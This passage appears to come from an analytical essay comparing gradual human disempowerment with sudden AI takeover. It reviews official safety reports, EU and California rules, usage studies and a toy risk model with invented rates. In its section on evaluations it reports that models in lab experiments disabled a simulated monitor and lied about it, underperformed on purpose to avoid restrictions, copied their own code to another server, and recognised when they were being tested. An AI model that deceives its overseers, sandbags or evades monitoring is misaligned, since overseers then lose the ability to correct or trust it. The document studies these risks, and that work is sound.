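Even so, Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to tell when people lost control. The twelve scenarios whose cost they could estimate include Critch and Russell's version of the production web. The estimate is $16.7 trillion, based on a comparison with the Great Depression, if people manage to shut down the automated companies, and $543.5 trillion if people die out before they can organise a defence. Stix and colleagues don't separately estimate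 the cost of the years in which people gradually lose influence, and they leave open how to measure disempowerment that doesn't end in extinction.

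## How official reports and laboratories classify and measure the two risks

Suppose the invented country were California, its procurement systems ran on one of the most advanced AI models, and people died when the systems locked out the ministers. State law would require the model's developer to report the incident within fifteen days, but it would not have required any report during the fifteen years in which the ministries handed over their work. Other official documents divide the risks in much the same way, calling for companies to test for a sudden loss of control and mostly leaving gradual loss to further research.

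### Active and passive loss of control

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a regular summary of what researchers know about advanced AI. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, or stop checking the systems because they trust them.

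Passive loss of control resembles gradual disempowerment but concerns people's oversight of AI decisions more than their influence over society. The 2025 edition focuses on active loss because researchers discuss it more often, and notes that they have studied passive loss very little.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the distinction between active and passive scenarios in the second edition, but moved it to a footnote. Their chapter on loss of control covers only active scenarios and appears under malfunctions, next to a chapter on unreliable systems. For passive scenarios, the footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy, which appears under systemic risks and "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

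That chapter mostly covers individuals who think less critically after relying on AI, accept its mistakes or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A tax office that can no longer collect taxes without AI doesn't clearly fit in either chapter. The gap is unlikely to be an oversight, since the writing group included Davidson, Douglas, Duvenaud, Kasirzadeh and Stix, who have all written about how the two risks relate. The chapter does mention that people with weaker decision-making skills might oversee AI less well in critical sectors, which is part of the staged account. But Bengio and colleagues call such effects on society "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to measure them.

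The definition of loss of control also changed between the editions, from people having "no clear path to regaining control" in 2025 to regaining control being extremely costly or impossible in 2026. A country that could regain control only by retraining its officials over ten years at enormous expense would have a clear path back, so it might not meet the 2025 definition, but it would meet the 2026 one. The newer wording therefore suits gradual loss better, although the chapter that uses it leaves out gradual loss.

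*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the newer definition to plan emergency responses, and separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. The impossible cases include futures in which people survive but no longer matter. The definition could therefore cover the end state of gradual disempowerment, but an emergency plan also needs a triggering event.

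Calling loss of control a malfunction fits some cases better than others. The term presumably fits a system that deceives its developer, but not one that does exactly what a ministry asks for fifteen years, even if nobody in the ministry can still do the work. Both editions also discuss the possibility that people could lose control because somebody deliberately told a system to resist interference.

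### Who has to assess what

Neither edition is binding, but Google DeepMind uses part of its approach to safety to decide how to release its models. In describing this approach, Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They set structural risks aside because each one often needs its own solution, and because a developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions.

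The paper acknowledges that many real cases will combine several categories. For example, a misaligned system might persuade a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which combines misalignment and misuse. The paper recommends using the remedies for each category in such cases, and leaves remedies for particular combinations to future work. This advice works well for the example, since the paper covers both misalignment and misuse. If a misaligned system took over a ministry that had lost its staff, the same advice would lead to better monitoring of the system, but the paper offers no remedy for the loss of staff.

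The clearest duties in Europe come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the European Union's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

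For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable risk levels based on what its model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. Before releasing the model, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. Outside evaluators usually have to test the model too.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In principle, this could include a minister who is afraid to shut down the model running the benefits system because nobody could pay pensions without it. But the causes the code lists, such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking, are nearly all features of the model. A company that worked through the list would probably test its model without checking whether people could still pay pensions if it were shut down.

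Companies must also look for other risks to society, and the code's examples include harm to democratic processes and concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment could qualify, but only if the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. That might not be true in the invented country, where ministries adopted AI because it was cheap. A cheap model two years behind the best one may be good enough to process building permits.

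European law and the international reports use "systemic" differently, which makes their classifications harder to compare. In European law, "systemic risk" includes loss of control, and so would cover an AI takeover. The international reports use "systemic" for effects on jobs and autonomy, and classify loss of control separately.

*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an advanced model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by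 default every three months.

The requirement of a single incident excludes almost all gradual loss. If a hundred agencies each lose a few experienced officials every year, the harm doesn't happen on any one date, and no agency suffers a billion dollars of damage. From 2027, the law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe.

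In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a legally non-binding research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists assessing loss of control as one priority and, for the first time, makes societal resilience a separate area. Resilience here means preparing society for misuse and failures of AI, for example by patching vulnerable software faster. This would help after an attack, but preserving people's influence is a different aim.

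### Whether anyone has to assess the interaction

None of these documents requires anyone to estimate how much erosion raises the chance of a takeover. The European Commission comes closest. In its code, it asks companies to consider whether one risk could trigger others, lists a vulnerable social environment as a possible source of risk, and requires a judgement about overall risk as well as each risk separately. A conscientious company could use these provisions to study how far its customers depend on its model, but others could write a paragraph about cascading risks and do nothing more.

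The Singapore agenda identifies a way the two risks may already overlap. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to understand and check the oversight. These developers are giving up part of their ability to notice a misaligned system, which would probably first appear at their companies. The agenda calls for research on how to verify oversight delegated to AI, but does not call for measuring how much the delegation raises the risk.

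There are good reasons to assess the two risks separately. A developer can test whether its model deceives people, and a regulator can punish a developer that fails to test. But the developer can't decide how many procurement officers a foreign ministry keeps. If the law held it responsible for both, it might reasonably ignore the part it couldn't control.

Separate assessments also make it easier to set thresholds. A company can check whether a model completes a dangerous task in a test. A comparable limit for delegation is harder to choose, because a ministry that gives AI 80% of its work may be safer than one that gives it 30%, if the first could take the work back within a day and the second could not.

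Stix and colleagues add that vague definitions make false alarms more likely. They cite a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that could include a shopping assistant that gives a customer legal advice. If an emergency office received a report every time a ministry automated a department, its staff would soon stop reading the reports. To avoid false alarms, Stix and colleagues put minor failures in a separate category, "deviations", below the more serious degrees of loss of control.

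These arguments support separate duties but don't show that the risks are independent. Building inspectors and fire brigades also have separate duties, but a fire brigade still wants inspectors to tell it which buildings have no sprinklers. Without similar sharing of information, official assessments reproduce the fragmentation that Kasirzadeh described.

The thresholds depend on a system's surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that an AI system would need greater abilities to undermine control if people improved their oversight and safeguards. If oversight and safeguards weakened, lesser abilities should be enough. Suppose a system needs a capability score of 100 to defeat a ministry's safeguards, and its developer sets a limit of 80 to leave a margin. Five years later the ministry has lost its experienced staff, and a score of 75 is enough. A model that scores 78 would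 fall within the developer's limit but could still defeat the safeguards.

The European Commission expects companies to review their methods at least once a year and to consider how people use their models, so the developer could lower its limit. But the developer would first have to learn that the ministry's staff had gone, and none of these documents requires the ministry to tell it.

### What researchers measure about erosion

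*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of people losing influence to AI in everyday use, analysed conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a single week in December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A more capable one rated the danger to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions in the rest as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

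The most common severe danger was distorted belief, at 0.076% of conversations. In these cases, the assistant often agreed with a user's delusions, for example by confirming that the security services were following the user. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe dangers appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

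Actual harm was harder to see. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they had followed the AI's advice to send messages or take other actions that didn't reflect their own values, and they often said they regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to tell it.

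The severe rates depend on how well the rating model separates "severe" from "moderate". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Suppose 2% of all conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in fifty of those as severe. These mistakes alone would add 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half the rate reported for distorted belief.

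A separate analysis of conversations with user feedback found that moderate and severe dangers became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is uncertain, but may include changes in the models, in who leaves feedback, or in how much those users trust AI.

The study's main limitation for the staged account is its definition of disempowerment. It counts a lost skill only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is therefore not disempowered. That is sensible for an individual, but in the invented country the lockout was dangerous because of the forgotten skill. The study also removed technical work and used only consumer conversations, so it left out much of the delegation that might make an institution dependent on AI.

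Other research comes closer to measuring lost capacity. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. They also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or they already had a favourable view of AI.

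Evidence about the growth of delegation is cruder. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Casper and Mindermann report that companies released many more AI agents during 2025 and gave them more autonomy, and that the trend continued into 2026. These trends show that people are handing over more work, but not how much of it they could take back or how quickly. A company that lets an agent write its software but keeps ten programmers who understand the code could take the work back more easily than one that has dismissed them, but the figures would count both as users.

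### What evaluators measure about takeover

Bengio and colleagues divide the risk of active loss of control into three parts: whether a system has the abilities it would need, whether it tends to use them against people, and whether its surroundings give it the opportunity. Most testing concerns the first two. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. Others scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told was its own code.

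Those experiments date from 2025 or earlier and used systems much less capable than today's. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By July, Casper and Mindermann had described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may show only that a model behaves well during tests.

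Bengio and colleagues report that test results nevertheless led several companies to release new models with added safeguards in 2025, because the tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

These decisions support the case for separate assessments. The companies tested for a specific danger and added safeguards when they could not rule it out, without first having to settle whether humanity was gradually losing influence. The same tests would not have flagged a model that led thousands of offices to dismiss the people who could do the work without it.

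They are weaker evidence about takeover, because the danger was misuse by people. Even a test that found a model deceptive would not show how much harm it could do, which also depends on what the model can reach and who can stop it. A deceptive model that only drafts letters for a careful office might cause only embarrassment. The same model might do far more damage in a power company that had laid off its control-room staff. Bengio and colleagues treat such differences as part of a system's surroundings, which they assess by how critical its work is, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. The power company would count as a critical setting on their list, but the list doesn't include whether the company could run the grid by hand.

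### What would measure the link

None of the studies described here observes both erosion and an attempt by AI to gain control. *Who's in Charge?* follows people whose assistant isn't trying to gain control, and the laboratory experiments put a misbehaving model in an artificial setting with no society around it. The studies of doctors and of people checking AI suggestions each examine part of the link between the two risks. A direct study would test whether people who have relied on AI for a long time become worse at catching a system that is deliberately misleading them.

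Researchers would need to compare organisations that use the same model with the same permissions but differ in how well they could manage without it. They would have to record how long each organisation took to notice a fault, whether it could stop the system, and how long it took to restore the service by other means. Comparing countries would not be enough, because those that delegate the most will probably also use the most capable AI. A higher rate of serious incidents there might be due to the stronger systems rather than to people being less able to manage without them.

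Ordinary outages could provide some of this information with little effort. When a popular AI service fails for a day, some offices keep working and others send everyone home. But a crashed service doesn't resist repair, so an outage is a better measure of dependence than of vulnerability to takeover.

Researchers could get closer with an experiment that randomly assigns teams to do a job with or without AI for six months, then gives every team the same system with the same hidden sabotage. If 80% of the teams that had worked without AI contained the sabotage, compared with 60% of the teams that had used it, the study would need roughly 80 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. That would be expensive but possible. It would still show only how small teams cope with a planted fault, which is very different from how a state copes with a system that is more capable than its officials.

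It would also miss half of the problem. If *E* is erosion, the chance of a takeover in a given period is roughly

P(attempt | *E*) × P(success | attempt, *E*).

The team experiment measures only the second term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. But a misaligned system might wait until people were too weak to stop it, in which case erosion would also make an attempt more likely. Suppose erosion raises the chance of an attempt from 10% to 20%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds from 20% to 40%. The risk of takeover then quadruples, from 2% to 8%, but a study that measured only success would show it doubling.

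Evaluators could test the first term with methods they already use. They could place a model in a simulated company, tell it in half the trials that the staff can run everything without it and in the other half that they can't, and compare how often it disables the monitoring. A clear difference would be hard to dismiss. Finding no difference would prove little, because a model that recognised the test might behave well in both cases.

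AI companies could test the second term on their own teams. They are now handing safety work to AI and know which teams have delegated the most. They could plant harmless sabotage in the work those teams review, record how often a person notices, and repeat the test as the teams delegate more.

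## What each account changes in a threat model, with a worked example

After the lockout in the invented country, a neighbouring government might ask its officials for a threat model, a chain from causes to harm that names the actors, the steps and the points where someone could intervene. An official who holds the separate account would draw two chains, one from cheap software through unfilled vacancies to a state that nobody can direct, and one from a misaligned system to a lockout. An official who holds the staged account would draw the same chains and add an arrow from the unfilled vacancies to the lockout. One who holds the reductive account would draw a single chain, starting with the systems' goals and the people they served.

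Suppose the government pays 3,000 officials to keep practising procurement by hand. The benefit depends on how structural risk and takeover are related. On the separate account, the practice protects citizens' influence but has no effect on a takeover. On the staged account, it also makes a lockout less likely to succeed. On the reductive account, it delays a takeover at best, because the danger comes from the systems' goals or from whoever controls the systems.

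### The cases side by side

The table compares the main proposals with the usual argument for takeover.

| Case | Who acts | Is power-seeking needed? | What triggers the end | When recovery becomes impossible | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual takeover argument | One or more misaligned AI systems | Yes | The systems seize control | When the seizure succeeds | Alignment and safeguards |
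| Christiano | Many misaligned AI systems | Only for the sudden breakdown | A shock that makes many systems fail together | When society can't survive without the failing systems | Intent alignment |
| Critch | Automated companies | No | No single event | When people depend on the companies for basic needs | Agreements between companies and states |
| Kasirzadeh | Many ordinary AI systems and their users | No | A shock to a fragile society | At the collapse | Monitoring across sectors |
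| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | No | No single event | When strikes and other refusals stop working | Limits on AI and stronger human influence |
| Davidson | Misaligned AI or a small human elite | In the most worrying cases | A seizure, or none if power concentrates slowly | Possibly before anyone notices a planned seizure | Alignment and checks on concentrated power |
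| *Disempowerment spirals* | Any threat that weakens the response to it | No | None needed | At a threshold well before the end | Early action and greater capacity to respond |
| Stix and colleagues | An AI system with extensive access | No | Misalignment or malfunction | When people can no longer contain the failure | Limits on access and permissions |

Planners can rehearse for a threat that has a trigger. A government can practise for a blackout, or for a morning when its procurement system ignores orders. The production web doesn't happen on any particular day, so the government can't rehearse for it and would have to set limits in advance, such as a minimum number of offices that can work without AI.

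Whether the AI seeks power affects how long a safeguard lasts. Planners have to assume that a power-seeking system will study the safeguards and change its behaviour to get around them. In ordinary delegation, the AI isn't trying to get around the safeguard, so one that works this year will probably work next year unless people stop paying for it.

The accounts disagree most about when it becomes too late to act. Davidson argues that people may notice a takeover or an AI-assisted coup only when they can no longer stop it, whereas they could watch gradual disempowerment develop, learn more about it and use powerful AI to respond. But Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think people usually pass the critical threshold while they still have considerable power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might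 be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. He expected the loss of control to come through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people. If that is right, it could become too late to stop the slow process before it is too late to stop a takeover. Davidson's argument works better for losses that people can see, such as jobs, than for lost skills, which people in an office may not notice until they need them.

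The accounts also differ over how many people would have to act. A commenter under *Disempowerment spirals* suggested that if power is hierarchical enough, the outcome depends mostly on what five world leaders do. Then the leaders would mainly need ways to talk to one another and agreements they could enforce without trust. The commenter wanted researchers who worry about systemic risk to show in detail when this assumption fails. Kulveit tries to do this in answering Davidson, by arguing that leaders don't really control their institutions.

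### AI delegates and their two effects

AI delegates appeal to people on both sides of the debate. Kulveit and colleagues include them among their remedies, and Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could fix many of the problems with overseeing a state. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for lawmaking. Politicians rely on their own beliefs about what people need, and elections correct those beliefs only occasionally, so AI representatives could bring the law closer to people's actual interests. The article adds that people might still not want AI to replace them completely, however well aligned it was.

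There is some evidence that AI can predict a citizen's views better than party loyalty can. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two policies from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed people always preferred policies from the candidate on their side of politics.

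The same delegates would give AI systems an accepted role in making law, which a power-seeking system would otherwise have to win. Suppose 30 million citizens use delegates built on one company's model. If the model is misaligned, it could swing a referendum on AI regulation by slightly changing each delegate's advice, without locking anyone out. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a related danger in liquid democracy, where voters can pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. One capable AI agent could collect many votes this way. In experiments the paper cites, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and liquid democracy did worse than a simple majority vote.

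In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied AI delegates on a public website of the same name, where each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views and joins debates while they are away. The similarity between opinions in a debate averaged 0.745 out of a maximum of 1 when agents wrote them from their notes, compared with 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

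Users could correct anything their agents had written, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. Corrections that changed an agent's notes still didn't change what the agent had already said in similar debates.

The sample included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users had little at stake in the debates. Some may have left their agents' opinions alone because they agreed with them. But people who rarely check their agents may not notice if the agents start to serve someone else. And if agents think alike, a fault in one is more likely to affect the others. Using models from several developers may not solve this, because agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

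Outsiders could also try to influence honest delegates. Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks on AI-assisted public debates by adding text designed to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. The attacks' success depended partly on how evenly opinion was divided and on the style of argument. A power-seeking AI might therefore gain influence without being anyone's delegate.

The conflict also affects how much freedom to give an AI representative. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses an old distinction between a delegate, who acts as the voters would, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement about what is best. An AI that only follows instructions is easier to check, but the citizen needs the time and knowledge to instruct it. One that uses its own judgement needs less input from the citizen but has more opportunity to misuse its position. A country could limit AI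 representatives to giving advice, or require citizens to approve a sample of their decisions, but each precaution leaves people with more of the work.

Some remedies for lost influence give AI no authority. Davidson suggests a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on the government redistributing wealth every year. The government would still have to enforce the law and protect their investments.

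### Twenty years with invented rates

A simple model with invented numbers can show where the separate and staged accounts disagree. Society starts intact and erodes at a rate of *r* = 5% a year. AI takes over at a rate of *a* = 0.5% a year while society is intact and *b* = 4% once it has eroded. An eroded society can also become permanently disempowered without a takeover, at a rate of *d* = 2% a year. The model stops when either takeover or permanent disempowerment occurs.

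These are continuous rates, so a 5% rate on its own means a chance of 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%, in a single year. To find the chance of an outcome, one multiplies its rate by the average number of years in which it could happen. Over twenty years, society spends an average of

*Y* = [1 − exp(−20(*r* + *a*))] / (*r* + *a*) = [1 − exp(−1.1)] / 0.055 ≈ 12.13

years intact. The average number of years it spends eroded is

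*Z* = *r* / (*b* + *d* − *r* − *a*) × {*Y* − [1 − exp(−20(*b* + *d*))] / (*b* + *d*)} = 10 × (12.130 − 11.647) ≈ 4.83.

The chances of takeover and disempowerment are then

P(takeover) = *aY* + *bZ* = 0.061 + 0.193 ≈ 25.4%

P(disempowerment) = *dZ* = 0.02 × 4.83 ≈ 9.7%.

About 6.1 percentage points of the takeover risk arise before erosion and 19.3 after it. After twenty years, society has a 33% chance of still being intact and a 32% chance of having eroded without reaching either final outcome.

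If people prevented erosion completely, the chance of takeover would fall to

1 − exp(−20 × 0.005) = 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

Complete prevention is unrealistic, but even halving the erosion rate would reduce the chance of takeover to 18.8%.

If people eliminated takeover instead, by setting *a* and *b* to zero, disempowerment would become *more* likely. Society would spend an average of 6.40 years eroded instead of 4.83, so the chance of disempowerment would rise to

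0.02 × 6.40 ≈ 12.8%.

Preventing takeover affects disempowerment here only by giving a society that would have been taken over more time to become disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that we can infer little about the overall risk from blocking one route to catastrophe until we have checked the others.

A model based on the separate account could keep *r* and *d* the same but set the takeover rate at 1.55% in both states. Society would then spend about 11.15 years intact and 5.29 eroded, which gives

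P(takeover) = 0.0155 × (11.15 + 5.29) ≈ 25.5%.

This is almost the same risk as before, but preventing erosion would no longer reduce it. The chance of takeover would be

1 − exp(−20 × 0.0155) = 1 − exp(−0.31) ≈ 26.7%.

The slight rise occurs because the model treats a disempowered society as safe from takeover. If AI could still take over such a society at the same rate, the chance of takeover would be 26.7% with or without erosion.

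The two models therefore differ in the ratio of the takeover rates, *b*/*a*. It is 8 in the staged model and 1 in the separate one. Intermediate ratios can produce nearly the same overall risk:

| Takeover rate, intact | Takeover rate, eroded | Ratio | Takeover within 20 years | Takeover if people prevent erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55% | 1.55% | 1 | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| 1.17% | 2.34% | 2 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
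| 0.8% | 3.2% | 4 | 25.4% | 14.8% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 8 | 25.4% | 9.5% |

Two people could thus agree that a takeover has a one-in-four chance and still disagree about whether preventing erosion would lower that chance. A takeover in an eroded society wouldn't settle the disagreement, because about a third of takeovers in the separate model also happen after erosion, only because society is eroded some of the time.

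The ratio also has to compare the same AI in two societies. Otherwise, the effect of a shared cause, such as a race between developers, could be mistaken for an effect of erosion. Grey and Segerie use the term "risk amplifiers" for factors that make every kind of AI risk more likely at once.

The model can also represent the conflict over AI delegates. Suppose they halve the erosion rate to 2.5% but double the takeover rate in an intact society to 1%. In the staged model, they still reduce the chance of disempowerment, from 9.7% to 5.5%. But they no longer protect against takeover, and its probability barely changes, at 25.3%.

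The dispute with the reductive account is mainly about *d*, the disempowerment rate. The 12.8% figure assumes that disempowerment continues at 2% a year after people have eliminated takeover. If aligning AI eliminated takeover and also cut the disempowerment rate to 0.2% a year, only 1.5% of societies would become disempowered within twenty years. 80,000 Hours lists a similar objection to working on gradual disempowerment, that advanced AI might help people solve it if they avoid the other risks. Davidson would also count many of the remaining cases as power concentration, which the model doesn't include.

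### Recovery, timing and sudden takeover

The model has no path from eroded back to intact. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for the same omission. If an eroded society recovered at a rate of 20% a year, the chance of takeover in the staged model would fall from 25.4% to 17.5%, and the chance of disempowerment from 9.7% to 4.9%. But trying to recover can be dangerous. In the invented country, the systems locked the ministers out only after parliament voted to return procurement to people.

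Fixed rates also leave out AI systems that wait for society to weaken before they attempt a takeover. If people prevented erosion, those systems might eventually try anyway, with a lower chance of success. If these attempts raised the takeover rate in an intact society from 0.5% to 1%, preventing erosion would leave an 18.1% chance of takeover instead of 9.5%.

An AI could also cause the erosion, in which case the model's erosion rate *r* would depend partly on the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects power-seeking agents to manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom to decide. Even an AI that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops questioning it, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that the AI's answers affect how quickly this happens. A test before release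 might therefore find that no single answer could do much harm, although the same answer could do more harm a year later, when the user trusts the system more.

The model includes takeover without prior erosion only as a small, constant risk. It leaves out the possibility that a sudden advance produces an AI strong enough to win against any society. If such systems added one percentage point to the takeover rate in both states, the chance of takeover in the staged model would rise to 38.2%, and preventing erosion would reduce it only to 25.9%.

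The line between "intact" and "eroded" is hard to draw in practice. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, everyone could use AI to write all their code without being disempowered. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

The model also treats the world as one society that is either taken over or not. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while people still controlled Japan and its robot army. A takeover rate for the whole world couldn't represent that outcome.

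### Dimensions and pathways instead of categories

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers another way to describe these combinations. It compares six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions: intent, competency (whether AI causes harm by succeeding or by failing), entity (whether people, AI or both cause the harm), polarity (one agent or several), linearity (whether the harm follows directly or through feedback), reach (whether the harm affects outsiders) and order (whether the harm is a direct effect or a later consequence).

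Chin describes sudden loss of control as the work of one capable AI whose actions lead directly to harm, and gradual loss as unintentional, involving several agents and developing through feedback. Chin suggests mapping the interactions between AI agents for risks that involve several of them, and using a safety method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for risks that involve feedback.

Each pathway is a flowchart from a source of danger to the harm it causes. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts most precautions early in the chart, such as halting development when a model comes close to dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss of control, Chin puts most precautions later, because people want the general abilities that start the process. These later precautions include managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

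This would help describe the invented country, where the answers change once the systems lock the ministers out. If an analyst has to choose one category for the whole story, it will fit only half of it. Separate entries for the periods before and after the lockout would show where the precautions need to change.

Historical comparisons show why a single label can be misleading. Grey and Segerie use the 2010 flash crash as an example of a decisive failure, but Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control because financial firms had spent years automating their trading beforehand. Chin's precedent for sudden loss is the 1973 military coup in Chile, which came six months after President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote. But Chile had already been through mass strikes and very high inflation before the coup, so even this example may have had an earlier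 stage.

The seven dimensions omit speed and reversibility, which both matter a great deal here, although Chin cites other classifications that include them. Some entries are also uncertain. In the text, gradual loss can come from AI that succeeds or AI that fails, but the summary table lists only success. An analyst who relied on the table might test what an AI can do and forget to test how it fails. The text and the table also differ on whether gradual loss is always a direct effect.

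Chin analyses the risks independently and gives no probabilities, but acknowledges that real risks can interact. To represent the staged account, an analyst would have to join the two flowcharts. In the invented country, the analyst would draw an arrow from the retirement of the last trained procurement officer to the success of the lockout, then estimate how often the same system would succeed if that officer still worked there.
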